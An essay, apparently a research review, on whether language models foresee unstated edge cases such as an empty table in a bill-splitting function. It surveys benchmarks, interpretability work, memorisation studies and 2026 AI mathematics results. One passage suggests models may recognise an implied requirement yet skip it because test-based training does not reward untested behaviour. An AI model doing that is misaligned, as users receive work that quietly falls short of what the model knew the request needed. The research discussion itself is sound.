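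Researchers can test a written plan more easily than a hidden one because they can edit it. They could delete the empty table from the list, or add an unusual requirement, such as giving the spare cent to whoever booked the table, and have the model continue. If the code changed to match, the model would be following the list. If the code still checked for zero people after the deletion, something other than the list led the model to write that check. One such result would apply only to the kind of item edited, since a model might follow the list for unusual requirements but write common checks whether or not they are listed.

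### From rhymes to edge cases

The rabbit example is enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can't prepare for a later one. It is much weaker evidence that a model prepares for an unstated edge case, such as an empty table. In a couplet, the user has asked for a rhyme, the first line supplies the sound, and the form roughly fixes where the rhyming word goes. The prompt gives no such information about an unstated edge case, so the model has to find the requirement before it can plan to meet it.

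Rhyming may also be unusually easy. Maar and colleagues discuss the argument that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. They reply that models might still plan by simple rules of thumb, as people do when they speak, and that this is enough for a decent rhyme. Finding every input that could break a program may instead require a systematic search.

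A model that plans in one task may not plan in another. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. Models seem to learn to plan task by task, where planning most improves their predictions, so a model that doesn't plan its rhymes might still plan its code.

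The articles are probably a better comparison for the bill function than the rhymes, because the model writes the check for zero people before the division it protects, just as it writes "an" before "accountant". Researchers could look for a representation of the division as the model begins the function, and suppress it. If both the division and the check disappeared, the model had written the check to suit the division. If only the division disappeared, the model may just tend to start such functions with a check.

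Even the first result would not show whether the model had worked out that there might be nobody at the table. To test that, researchers would have to find a representation of the possibility itself, which is harder to identify than a feature for a word like "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen think their method could also be used to study behaviour that doesn't depend on a single word, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, but they note that few researchers have tried.

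## How often models handle cases the user left unstated

To find out how often models deal with problems nobody mentioned, researchers have to set many tasks and test the finished work, because tracing how a model came to write the check for zero people would explain only one check in one program. Patel and colleagues ran such tests in November 2026 with Foresight-SWE, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) built from defects that human programmers had missed.

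### Defects that got past people

Foresight-SWE consists of 212 pairs of software changes like the two Pytest ones, each made up of a faulty change and its later repair. To find them, the researchers searched 35 popular open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go. Some developers had noted which earlier change caused the problem they were repairing. In most cases, though, the researchers traced the lines that a repair altered back to the change that introduced them. The search produced 11,609 candidate pairs.

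Such tracing often identifies the wrong change, such as one that only moved the faulty lines to another file. Patel and colleagues therefore used language models to remove pairs in which the first change hadn't really caused the defect, or in which nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, such as when a project withdrew a change because its users disliked it. They then rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both changes and ran its tests. They kept a pair only if the tests that came with the repair failed on the first change and passed after the second. Of the 492 pairs that passed all the checks, they chose 212. A co-author who had not helped to build the benchmark reviewed a tenth of the pairs and found about 91% of them valid.

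Half of the defects had gone unrepaired for at least 88 days, although the language model that graded the tasks estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

Eleven models attempted the first change in each pair without being told of the later defect. They worked as coding agents that could explore the project, edit its files and run programs. In the main score, a task counts only if the model's code passes all the tests for both the requested change and the later defect.

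On average, the models completed the requested change in 60.7% of tasks, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%, or about a quarter of the changes they completed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of tasks, and the worst did both in 6.1%. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most changes, at 92%, but did both in only 20.8% of tasks.

The anticipation score counts only the tests for the later defect. Qwen3.5-27B scored 26.0% on it, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Qwen3.5-27B completed 18.4% of the changes and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.4%. One likely reason is that some of the original changes broke something that had worked before, so a model that failed to make such a change left it working. The main score is better evidence of foresight because it gives no credit for this kind of failure.

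All eleven models failed one task whose solution takes a single extra step. A Python library checked the order of a class's fields and then ran a function that the library's users could supply. The task was to change the order of these operations. After the change, the library reads the function's output twice, and users often supply a generator, which produces items one at a time and allows only one reading:

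```python
fields = (name for name in ["total", "people"])
list(fields)    # ["total", "people"]
list(fields)    # []
```

The second read returns no items. The eventual fix changed one line so that the library first copies the items into a tuple, a fixed list that code can read any number of times.

Models also scored lower on defects that silently produce a wrong result (12.5% on average) than on those that raise an error (18.5%). In the bill function, an empty table would raise an error, while the missing cent would go unreported.

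### Would people have done better?

These scores don't show that models foresee less than programmers do. Every task comes from a defect that a programmer missed, so the programmers' original changes would all score zero. The cases they did foresee never needed a repair, so they never entered the benchmark.

The models' average of 14.8% against the programmers' zero also doesn't show that models foresee more than people. On a similar benchmark built from the models' mistakes, the models would score zero and the programmers would probably score higher. A fair comparison, which Patel and colleagues did not run, would give the same tasks to programmers who know nothing about the later repairs.

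Bug reports provide evidence that people often miss unstated cases. Django, a widely used framework for building websites, received 4,225 tickets in the five years to August 2026. Its developers classified 1,988 of them as bugs and fixed 947, or about one every two days.

A study by the research organisation METR, described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, comes closest to a human comparison. Four developers who maintain well-known projects reviewed code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the automated tests.

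Some of those rejections were for poor style, and the newest models in the study date from 2025, so the study is weak evidence of how well today's models foresee defects. But experienced maintainers turned down almost a third of the work that their own projects had accepted, which shows that "what a competent programmer would have done" is a less definite standard than it sounds.

### Noticing a defect and fixing it

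A model might score badly on Foresight-SWE because it doesn't notice the defect or because it can't fix it. To find out which, Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models and asked them to fix it. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with their average of 19.9% on the main score.

The two figures aren't quite comparable. When the defect is already known, a model only has to write the repair, while the main score also requires it to complete the original change. But even among the changes these five models completed, only about 27% avoided the defect, so most of the gap must come from failures to detect it.

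The researchers also added a paragraph to the task, telling the models that the description might not cover every edge case and asking them to work out the rest from the surrounding code without altering unrelated parts. Separately, they had the models inspect and correct their finished work with the review command built into their coding tools. The table gives the main score, followed in brackets by the share of requested changes the model completed.

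| Instructions | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 24.5% (77.8%) | 18.4% (84.4%) | 17.0% (59.9%) |
| Asked to consider edge cases | 32.5% (75.5%) | 31.6% (82.5%) | 13.7% (44.8%) |
| Reviewed its own work | 35.8% (68.4%) | 24.1% (69.8%) | 18.4% (57.1%) |
| Both | 35.8% (64.6%) | 32.5% (70.3%) | 14.2% (42.5%) |

Asking for edge cases helped the two stronger models a lot but made Sonnet 5 worse. Reviewing raised the main score of all three, although the paper's introduction says that review tools did not help. Both methods usually had a downside, because models broke the requested change while dealing with other problems.

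For example, in one task from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, the original developer had fixed a fault that released some connections too early, but the fix also made closing a connection follow the same steps as releasing it. Without extra instructions, Opus 5 took the same approach and introduced the same defect. When asked to consider edge cases, it kept the two operations separate, but its extra cleanup changes made the tests for the original task fail.

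An independent test in Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* found an even larger gap. Five models wrote code with ten common weaknesses, then caught the serious problem 13% of the time when reviewing it and every time when asked what could break in production. In one example, a program that fails to reach a payment service retries after one second, then two, then four. If many copies fail at about the same moment, they all retry together and overwhelm the service again. The models explained this correctly when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once, but that question contains most of the answer, so some of the foresight came from the person asking.

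Telling a model to look for defects helps much less when it has to search a whole project. 杨 (2026), in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes SWE-sweep, a benchmark of 4,100 past defects in 100 projects. The agents are told to look for defects, and the benchmark includes only those that a reader could find from the code itself. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, repaired 9.5% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 4.7%. These scores are not directly comparable with those on Foresight-SWE, where the defect is always close to the change the model is making.

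People who hold the only-prediction view can easily explain the gap between noticing and fixing. On their view, a model given an ordinary request tends to write typical code, including the typical mistakes, and tends to repair a defect when given a description of it. Opus 5's first attempt at the aiohttp task fits this explanation well. So do the generally low scores, since a model that adds only the checks programmers usually write should miss the cases they usually overlook.

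Those who think models anticipate unforeseen cases can point out that the paragraph about edge cases named no defect, yet it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 13 percentage points. The model must already have had enough information and skill to avoid those defects. A sceptic can reply that a request for edge cases simply makes careful code more likely, which is true but doesn't explain how the model works out which precautions a particular project needs. A habit of checking for zero, for example, would not have led it to keep closing a connection separate from releasing it.

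The gap alone supports neither view, because human developers show it in its most extreme form. The benchmark was built from 212 defects that people missed at first and later repaired. Missing them doesn't show that those developers weren't thinking. Finding a problem means searching through many things that could go wrong, and most of that search is over once somebody has described the problem.

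### Requirements that prompts leave out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, compared how often language models met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. They studied three ordinary tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements, keeping only those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and different prompts stated different ones, so the same requirement could be tested both ways.

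Models met requirements less often when the prompt left them out, by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, each being one requirement under one model and prompt, they met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers, so a developer could have left it out and hardly noticed a difference. In the other 58.9%, models may still have met many of the requirements most of the time.

The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary. Yang and colleagues think developers probably build these habits into models during post-training, because nearly everyone wants them. Models did worst on conditional requirements, the kind most like an empty table, where the share was 22.9%. These requirements apply only in certain situations; for example, a travel adviser should mention visas only if the trip crosses a border.

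The rate at which models met a requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. When developers updated a model, that rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write it.

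Because of this instability, a single good answer is weak evidence that a model worked out what the user needs. If a model mentions visas under one prompt but omits them under a slightly different one, it may have worked out what a traveller needs the first time, or the first prompt may just have made visas a likely topic.

The exact percentages are out of date, because the models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. Of these, o3-mini did best, at 44.7%, possibly because it reasons before answering. Newer models may well meet more unstated requirements, though the Foresight-SWE results suggest the conditional ones are still hard for them.

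### What a request implies

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that recent models had written and that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent looked for requirements that the code might violate and wrote new tests for them. It is unfair to blame a model for missing something that no reader could have inferred from the request, so a new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task description called for the behaviour. The study found that 34.4% of the solutions failed at least one of these tests.

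In one of the tasks, a model had to write code that lets users assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. Its code copied the values one at a time, which works when they come from another list but can fail when someone reverses a list by assigning it to itself backwards. With the list 10, 20, 30, the code first copies the 10 over the 30, so the 30 is no longer there to copy to the front, and the result is 10, 20, 10. The official tests didn't include assigning a list to itself, so the solution passed.

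The 34.4% also includes failures to meet requirements that the task states outright, so not all of it reflects a lack of foresight. One task required adding a column to a music program's database for the locations of album images. The model wrote code that used the column but never created it. The code passed because the official test only checked whether the program could find the image files.

Yao and colleagues use the models' own results to decide whether a reader could have inferred a requirement that the task doesn't state. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its otherwise successful solutions fail the new test for it. If no more than half of the models skip the requirement, they consider it inferable and count solutions that break it as wrong. If more than half skip it, they attribute the failures to an unclear request.

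One task was to write a program that monitors websites and reports a recovery after two successful checks in a row. The description didn't specify whether the program should report the number of successful checks as two or reset it to zero first. The reference solution reset it, but all seven of the model solutions examined reported two. Either choice is sensible, so it would be harsh to count the models' choice as an error.

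Under Yao and colleagues' rule, a requirement that most models miss counts as impossible to infer. All eleven models missed the generator problem in Foresight-SWE, so the rule would attribute the failure to the request, even though a programmer who knew that the library's users often supply generators could have worked it out. Foresight-SWE has the opposite bias, since it includes any defect that its judges considered foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw it. The rule therefore probably makes the models look better than they are, while Foresight-SWE may be too strict. A panel of experienced programmers who had read only the request and the code would be a better standard than either.

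Yao and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway. Reinforcement learning that relies on tests does not reward untested behaviour, and coding tools often instruct models to change as little as possible. Skipping recognised requirements could also partly explain the low scores on Foresight-SWE and why just asking for edge cases made such a difference to the stronger models.

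### When the guess is wrong

A model could raise its Foresight-SWE score by guarding against everything it can think of, as long as it didn't break the requested change. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not penalise unnecessary code. But users have to read and maintain that code, and some of it will be wrong for them, as the bill function's error message would be for the restaurant whose software needs an empty list.

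Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, measured a similar kind of overreach. They gave four coding agents a written requirement and a program, and asked for checks that would accept any program that met the requirement and reject any that broke it. No agent got this right on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The agents usually caught the faulty program, but they often rejected acceptable ones because they had treated incidental details of the given program as requirements. For example, a user might ask only that the shares of a bill add up to the total, and an agent might write a check that also requires the first person to pay the spare cent. That check would reject a function that charged the last person instead, even though the user might be happy with it.

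Wrong guesses are harder to detect when they concern what a user wants. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of unstated requirements outside programming, gives the example of a user who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Its makers suggest that the phone may still need to let emergency contacts through, and that simply silencing it would miss what the user meant. Many people would agree, but a patient who wanted no interruptions would be annoyed when the phone rang, and the request is the same in both cases.

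Users could try to prevent such guesses by stating everything, but Yang and colleagues found that models' success on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts listed more of them, with the largest drops in smaller models. Users also can't list cases they haven't thought of.

The model could instead ask the user what they want. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 software projects. Each began with a vague request, and the coding agent could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. Asking recovered only part of the performance agents lost by starting without the full description. Agents that obtained more of these details didn't necessarily pass more tests, because they often failed to keep track of the answers and build them into a working program. So a model may ask what should happen at an empty table, learn that the restaurant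 wants an empty list, and still write the error message.

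## Whether a case new to the user is also new to the model

The check for an empty table may surprise the user even though the model's training text contains thousands of similar checks. The less a case resembles anything in that text, the more a good answer suggests that the model worked something out.

### From copying to invention

The least impressive possibility is that the model copied. If someone had published a bill-splitting function containing the line `if people < 1`, and the model reproduced that line in response to a similar request, this would show that the model can store text and retrieve it at the right moment. The programmer who wrote the line would be the one who foresaw the case, as sceptics claim.

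In transfer, the model applies a check it learned from other programs, such as ones that calculate a class's average mark, to a program that divides a bill. This requires a pattern general enough to cover both the pupils in the class and the people at the table, but the pattern could be as shallow as "put a check above a division".

Recombination means putting familiar parts together in a way that no text has. Suppose the restaurant lets children eat free. A table of three children passes the code's check for zero people, but dividing the bill by the number of payers fails because there are none. Free meals and checks for zero are both common, but the model has to work out how one affects the other. A model that always checks the divisor for zero would get this right without working that out, so researchers would need to test several such combinations to tell the difference.

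With invention, no text contains the solution. For example, the restaurant's payment system might have a quirk that no programmer had ever guarded against, and the model would have to work out the precaution from a description of the system. Even then, it would use familiar ideas such as comparing two numbers, so the line between recombination and invention is blurred, as it is for human inventors.

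### Searching the training text

The most direct way to detect copying is to look for the model's words in its training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training text is open to researchers. While a user reads an answer, the tool highlights every stretch that appears word for word in the model's several trillion training tokens and shows the source documents. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or ChatGPT because their developers keep the training text private.

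Even a complete search of the training text for exact copies can mislead, as an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows. The researchers gave a small OLMo model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training text and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They then removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training text and trained a second model, which still completed a significant fraction of them word for word. Near-copies may have remained in the data, and some text is easy to continue once the pattern is clear.

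A search of the second model's training text would have found no match, suggesting that these completions were new. The same search for the first model would have found a match and suggested copying, although the model might have produced some of the same words without copying them. For a line as short and conventional as `if people < 1`, a match would be very weak evidence of copying.

### Tracing which documents mattered

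Researchers can also estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, whether or not the words match. An early example, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), ranked 5 million documents by their estimated influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The questions included forty that asked for facts and forty that required reasoning.

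Individual documents had much less influence on the reasoning than on the factual answers. In three of the four cases examined, a document that influenced one piece of mathematical reasoning also tended to influence others that used the same kind of calculation. The models seem to have transferred procedures learned from many documents to new numbers. If the bill function works the same way, a great many programs that guard against division by zero each had a small influence on its check.

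These estimates cover two models that are now old, and 5 million documents are only part of what such models learn from. The method also can't distinguish a shallow procedure from a deep one. A document that teaches a model to put a check above a division might be as influential as one that explains why dividing by zero fails.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

A model that relies on memory should do worse when a familiar task is changed so that the usual answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variations that have different details and solutions. Eleven leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations. They often confidently gave the remembered solution or supported their answer with reasons that no longer fitted the puzzle.

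*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found an even clearer effect with small changes to elementary problems. Scores fell by more than 50% on average, and often by more than 60% for the best models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the changed problems (a correlation of 0.72), so the original scores did reflect some general ability.

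A more charitable explanation for these failures is that a model may treat the change as a typing error and answer the question the user seems to have meant. A prompt designed to rule this out helped somewhat, though far from enough, and generally lowered scores on the original problems. The explanation still can't be dismissed altogether, because users want models to infer what they mean when a request leaves something out, and a model that "corrects" a puzzle may be doing the same thing when the user doesn't want it.

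That excuse is weaker when the model can decline to answer. *LastingBench* (2025) reworded questions to contradict the originals and let models reply that they didn't know. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions from one set, HotpotQA.

Whether a changed case is new to the model depends largely on the kind of change. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, such as new names and numbers, from changes that make the old method of solution fail. Renaming `people` as `guests` in the bill request would be a simple change, which a model could handle by transfer. Treating an empty table as a normal event that should produce an empty list would be a change of the second kind, because the usual error message would then be wrong.

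A model that copes with a reworded request may still be remembering the answer. *Reveree* (September 2026) tested agents on hacking challenges, in which the agent has to recover a secret string called a flag. Researchers reworded and renamed challenges that each model had already solved. On one collection, picoCTF, this changed the success rate by at most 5 points, even though the models could recall picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone. Rewording lowered the success rate more on another collection, NYU-CTF, where the models showed minimal recall. Perhaps the models still recognised the picoCTF challenges in their new wording.

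### Using problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had written when its training ended. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, models first solved five of the six in mid-2025. They weren't copying answers, but they could still have transferred or recombined techniques from older problems. The same techniques keep coming up, which is why contestants practise on old problems.

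For unstated cases, researchers could use software defects discovered after a model's training. They would have to keep collecting new ones, because later models may train on the published repairs. A new defect may also be a new instance of an old mistake. For example, if a programmer forgot to check for zero last week, a model that adds the check is handling a recent instance of a familiar problem.

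### Predicting orbits without gravity

Even when a case is certainly new, a model may handle it with a rule that happens to work there but fails elsewhere. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

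Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions on data it had not trained on were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on examples of the correct gravitational force and had it predict the force elsewhere. A model that already used something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples.

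Its predictions were poor. The researchers applied a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers to the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on one of the two masses, m₁, but not on the distance between the sun and the planet. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, which shows that the task was possible.

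Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict moves rarely suggested an illegal one. When the researchers trained a model further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so the model had recovered enough of the position to predict the next token.

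Shai and colleagues found that small transformers keep information about the whole future of a process. They looked for this information inside the model, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns a new task. A model could contain the information without using it to learn the new task, so the two findings may both be true even though they seem to conflict.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the failure came from how the data was presented to the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which bins were close together, and it never learned their positions accurately, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

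Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models ordinary coordinates, and added some noise during training so that the models learned to recover from small errors. Prediction improved, but Newton's law still didn't appear. What appeared depended on how many positions the model could use:

| Positions available to the model | Fit of probes for the force (R²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
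|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions apparently fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. The model given only two calculated something very close to Newton's force. The first made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Rewarding accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the model that represented the force less precisely.

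The reply weakens the impression that prediction leads to nonsense, since Kepler's ellipses are a real regularity. It offers less reassurance that a model will find the deeper rule unaided, because Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's law needs only two successive positions and limited the model accordingly. They also used probes to look for the force, and probes can't show that the model would apply it to a new task.

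Both studies used small models trained only on coordinates. A language model is also trained on explanations of gravity and of why division by zero fails, so it may well have learned the rule in a way these models could not. But it could still have the same gap when writing code, if it adds a check above every division without connecting the check to what would go wrong without it.

### The mathematics of late 2026

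Before November 20, 2026, no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied one. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's shared library, and several separate proof-checkers accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines, posted five days later, also passed.

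These checks show that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. Alpöge contributed a good deal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. That method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

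On October 6, OpenAI had also announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, still called the step from there to the full hypothesis a "very big leap forward". Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results used in the proof, so the proof is at least recombination on a very large scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to its "new ideas", and some of these may count as invention. It is harder to say how much of the invention was Claude's, because Alpöge set the direction and the two worked together throughout.

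Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's agents also resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out the results in Lean.

But this is weak evidence that a model notices cases nobody asked about. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so everyone involved knew what they were trying to prove. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap in it, so it would have exposed any case Claude overlooked. The bill function has no such safeguard, so without the check for zero, the error would appear only when somebody entered an empty table.

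The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude found in July, is closer to an edge case. The conjecture held that functions of a certain type can always be reversed, and the counterexample is one that can't. Mathematicians had tried to prove or disprove the conjecture for almost 90 years. The Week quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because there are many polynomials to check and machines are good at checking them. That seems a little ungenerous, but he is right that finding a counterexample is a different achievement from proving a theorem. Here too, someone had asked the question, and Alpöge thanked a friend for raising it.

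An earlier result, from August, comes closest to something nobody requested. Staff at Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the attempt it improved on what was known about how many of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude then offered to write a paper about its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. According to Scientific American, Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it.

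Claude evidently recognised that a partial result was worth reporting. This initiative was useful, but the result was still a step toward the goal Claude had been given. Claude didn't have to find a fault in the request itself, as a model must do to notice that a request for a bill function leaves out the case of an empty table.

### A test in an invented world

A better test would use a case where the usual precaution is wrong, as in the altered puzzles, and the right one is new, as in the 2026 mathematics, without telling the model that there is a problem to solve. Real exceptions to familiar rules are unsuitable because a model has probably read about them. In Lean, for example, dividing a whole number by zero gives zero rather than an error, and programmers have explained this publicly.

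Researchers could instead invent a market with its own way of collecting money, and give the model a short manual:

```
Payers pay in whole marks, one after another.
If a bill has no payers, the market settles it.
A payment of exactly 12 marks turns the counting gate over.
While turned over, the gate subtracts payments instead of adding them.
The gate resets before each bill.
```

The request would be for a function that lists what each person should pay, with the shares as equal as possible. The usual error message for zero people is wrong here, because a bill without payers is normal and the function should return an empty list.

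The unfamiliar problem arises when two people split a bill of 24 marks and each pays 12. The gate adds the first payment, turns over and subtracts the second, so it records that nobody has paid. Shares of 11 and 13 would work. The manual contains everything needed to work this out, but it has no example of a 24-mark bill and no warning that an equal split can fail.

A model that raises an error for zero payers and proposes 12 and 12 is doing what ordinary code usually does. A model that returns an empty list but still proposes 12 and 12 has followed one stated rule without working out what the others imply. A model that returns the empty list and does not propose 12 and 12 has handled a case that was new to it as well as to the user.

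The test would need several controls. In a second version of the manual, a payment of 12 marks would only ring a bell. If the model avoids shares of 12 there too, it is avoiding anything unusual, and its success in the first version would be weaker evidence that it anticipated the problem. In a third version, the researchers would point out the problem to check that the model can write the solution when told about it. Programmers should attempt the same tasks, and independent readers should confirm that the problem follows from the manual. The model should not have a working gate to experiment with, because a failed trial would reveal the problem.

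One market would prove little, so researchers would need hundreds, with different rules and not just different numbers. They would have to keep the markets private, or later models could learn the answers. Liu and colleagues' reply about orbits suggests also presenting the same rules in several forms, in case a model fails only because of the form.

A sceptic could object that the number 12 stands out in the manual, and that programmers routinely test any number a specification mentions. A model might have picked up that habit from their code. In the harder markets, the manual would therefore never state the dangerous amount, and the model would have to derive it from two rules that look harmless on their own.

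## When the word "anticipation" is warranted

If a language model passed the test in the invented market, we would still need to define "anticipation" to decide whether it had anticipated the problem. Biologists and robotics researchers faced the same question long before language models could write code, and some of their definitions are precise enough to test.

### Acting now on a prediction about later

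The classic definition comes from the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen (2012), whose *Anticipatory Systems* was first published in 1985. He defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and uses the model's predictions about a later time to control what it does now. Rosen uses this to explain how organisms can constantly prepare for things that haven't happened yet without the future affecting the present, which scientists normally rule out because a cause can't come after its effect. For example, a hiker who turns back at the sight of dark clouds is responding to a prediction of a storm, which already exists even though the storm doesn't.

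A thermostat, by contrast, switches the heating on once the room is cold. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which draws on Rosen to criticise the idea that minds are computers, classifies both thermostats and classical computer systems as reactive, meaning that only their present state and history determine what they do.

Rosen's definition doesn't specify how a system must get its predictive model or how good the model must be. In a preface to the second edition, his daughter Judith applies the definition to garden plants. In Western New York, native plants start to go dormant in mid to late August, in response to cues such as changing day length. Shops there also sell plants from places without such winters, and these keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. She takes such failures as proof that an internal model guides the plant, one that fits the climate its ancestors lived in.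 She thinks all instinct works this way.

If a plant's response to shorter days counts as a predictive model of winter, then a language model's habit of writing a check before a division could count as a predictive model of a crash. Under that broad definition, the bill function is enough to justify the word "anticipation", but the word then adds little to saying that the model tends to write the check.

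Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, start from the same theory and conclude that language models are merely reactive. They set four conditions for anticipation. The system must contain a model of something else, such as its surroundings. The model must run ahead, so that its present state corresponds to a later state of what it models. The system must act on the model's predictions. The model must also help to preserve something about the system, such as the organisation that keeps an organism alive.

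One argument against saying that language models anticipate is that their future states follow from their past states through fixed parameters. But this argument would also rule out anticipation in organisms, whose behaviour also follows from their past. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to his theory, stresses that anticipation doesn't violate causality.

They also argue that a set of next-token probabilities only summarises past correlations. That may be true of the probabilities without being true of the computation that produces them. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) cites evidence that a network trained on Othello moves built an internal model of the board's 64 squares and used it to choose its next move. This alone would not satisfy Rosen, because a model of the current board is not a prediction of a later one.

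Soto-Astorga and Letelier go further and argue that no computation could qualify, because a program can run on many kinds of hardware and so has no physical tie to the processes it models. This would exclude a flood barrier that closes before a storm because a weather program predicted it, even though such a barrier seems to fit Rosen's own definition very well. Their condition about self-preservation is a better reason to exclude language models, since a model stays intact even if it gets the bill wrong. But Rosen's short definition doesn't include that condition, so people can reasonably reject the condition.

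### Four kinds of anticipation

Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, define anticipatory behaviour as behaviour that depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs about the future, not only on the past and present. They distinguish four kinds.

In implicit anticipation, a system has no information about the future but still reacts in a way that suits it, because evolution or a designer has already shaped its reactions. *Anticipatory Mobile Computing* (2013) describes this, for software, as building the decisions into the program beforehand. A heating timer that comes on at six every morning is a simple example, because its owner expected to be cold at breakfast and the timer only keeps time.

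In payoff anticipation, a system predicts how good the result of each action will be, without having to predict what the result will be. A rat that has usually done better by turning left in a maze may expect a better result from turning left without representing what is there.

Sensory anticipation is prediction that helps with perception. Someone walking downstairs in the dark notices a missing step at once because they expected to feel it.

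In state anticipation, a system predicts a future situation and uses the prediction to decide what to do. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road may brake because a child might run after it. The LessWrong post defines anticipation as reasoning about possible continuations while working out the next token, which is roughly state anticipation applied to a model's own text.

Butz and colleagues describe a form of state anticipation, which they call preventive, that needs little computation. The system predicts only what will happen if it carries on as usual, and changes course only if the result would be bad. A model could naturally arrive at the check in the bill function this way. It would start from the obvious division, predict that the division fails when nobody is at the table, and add the `if` line, without having to consider every possible way to write the function.

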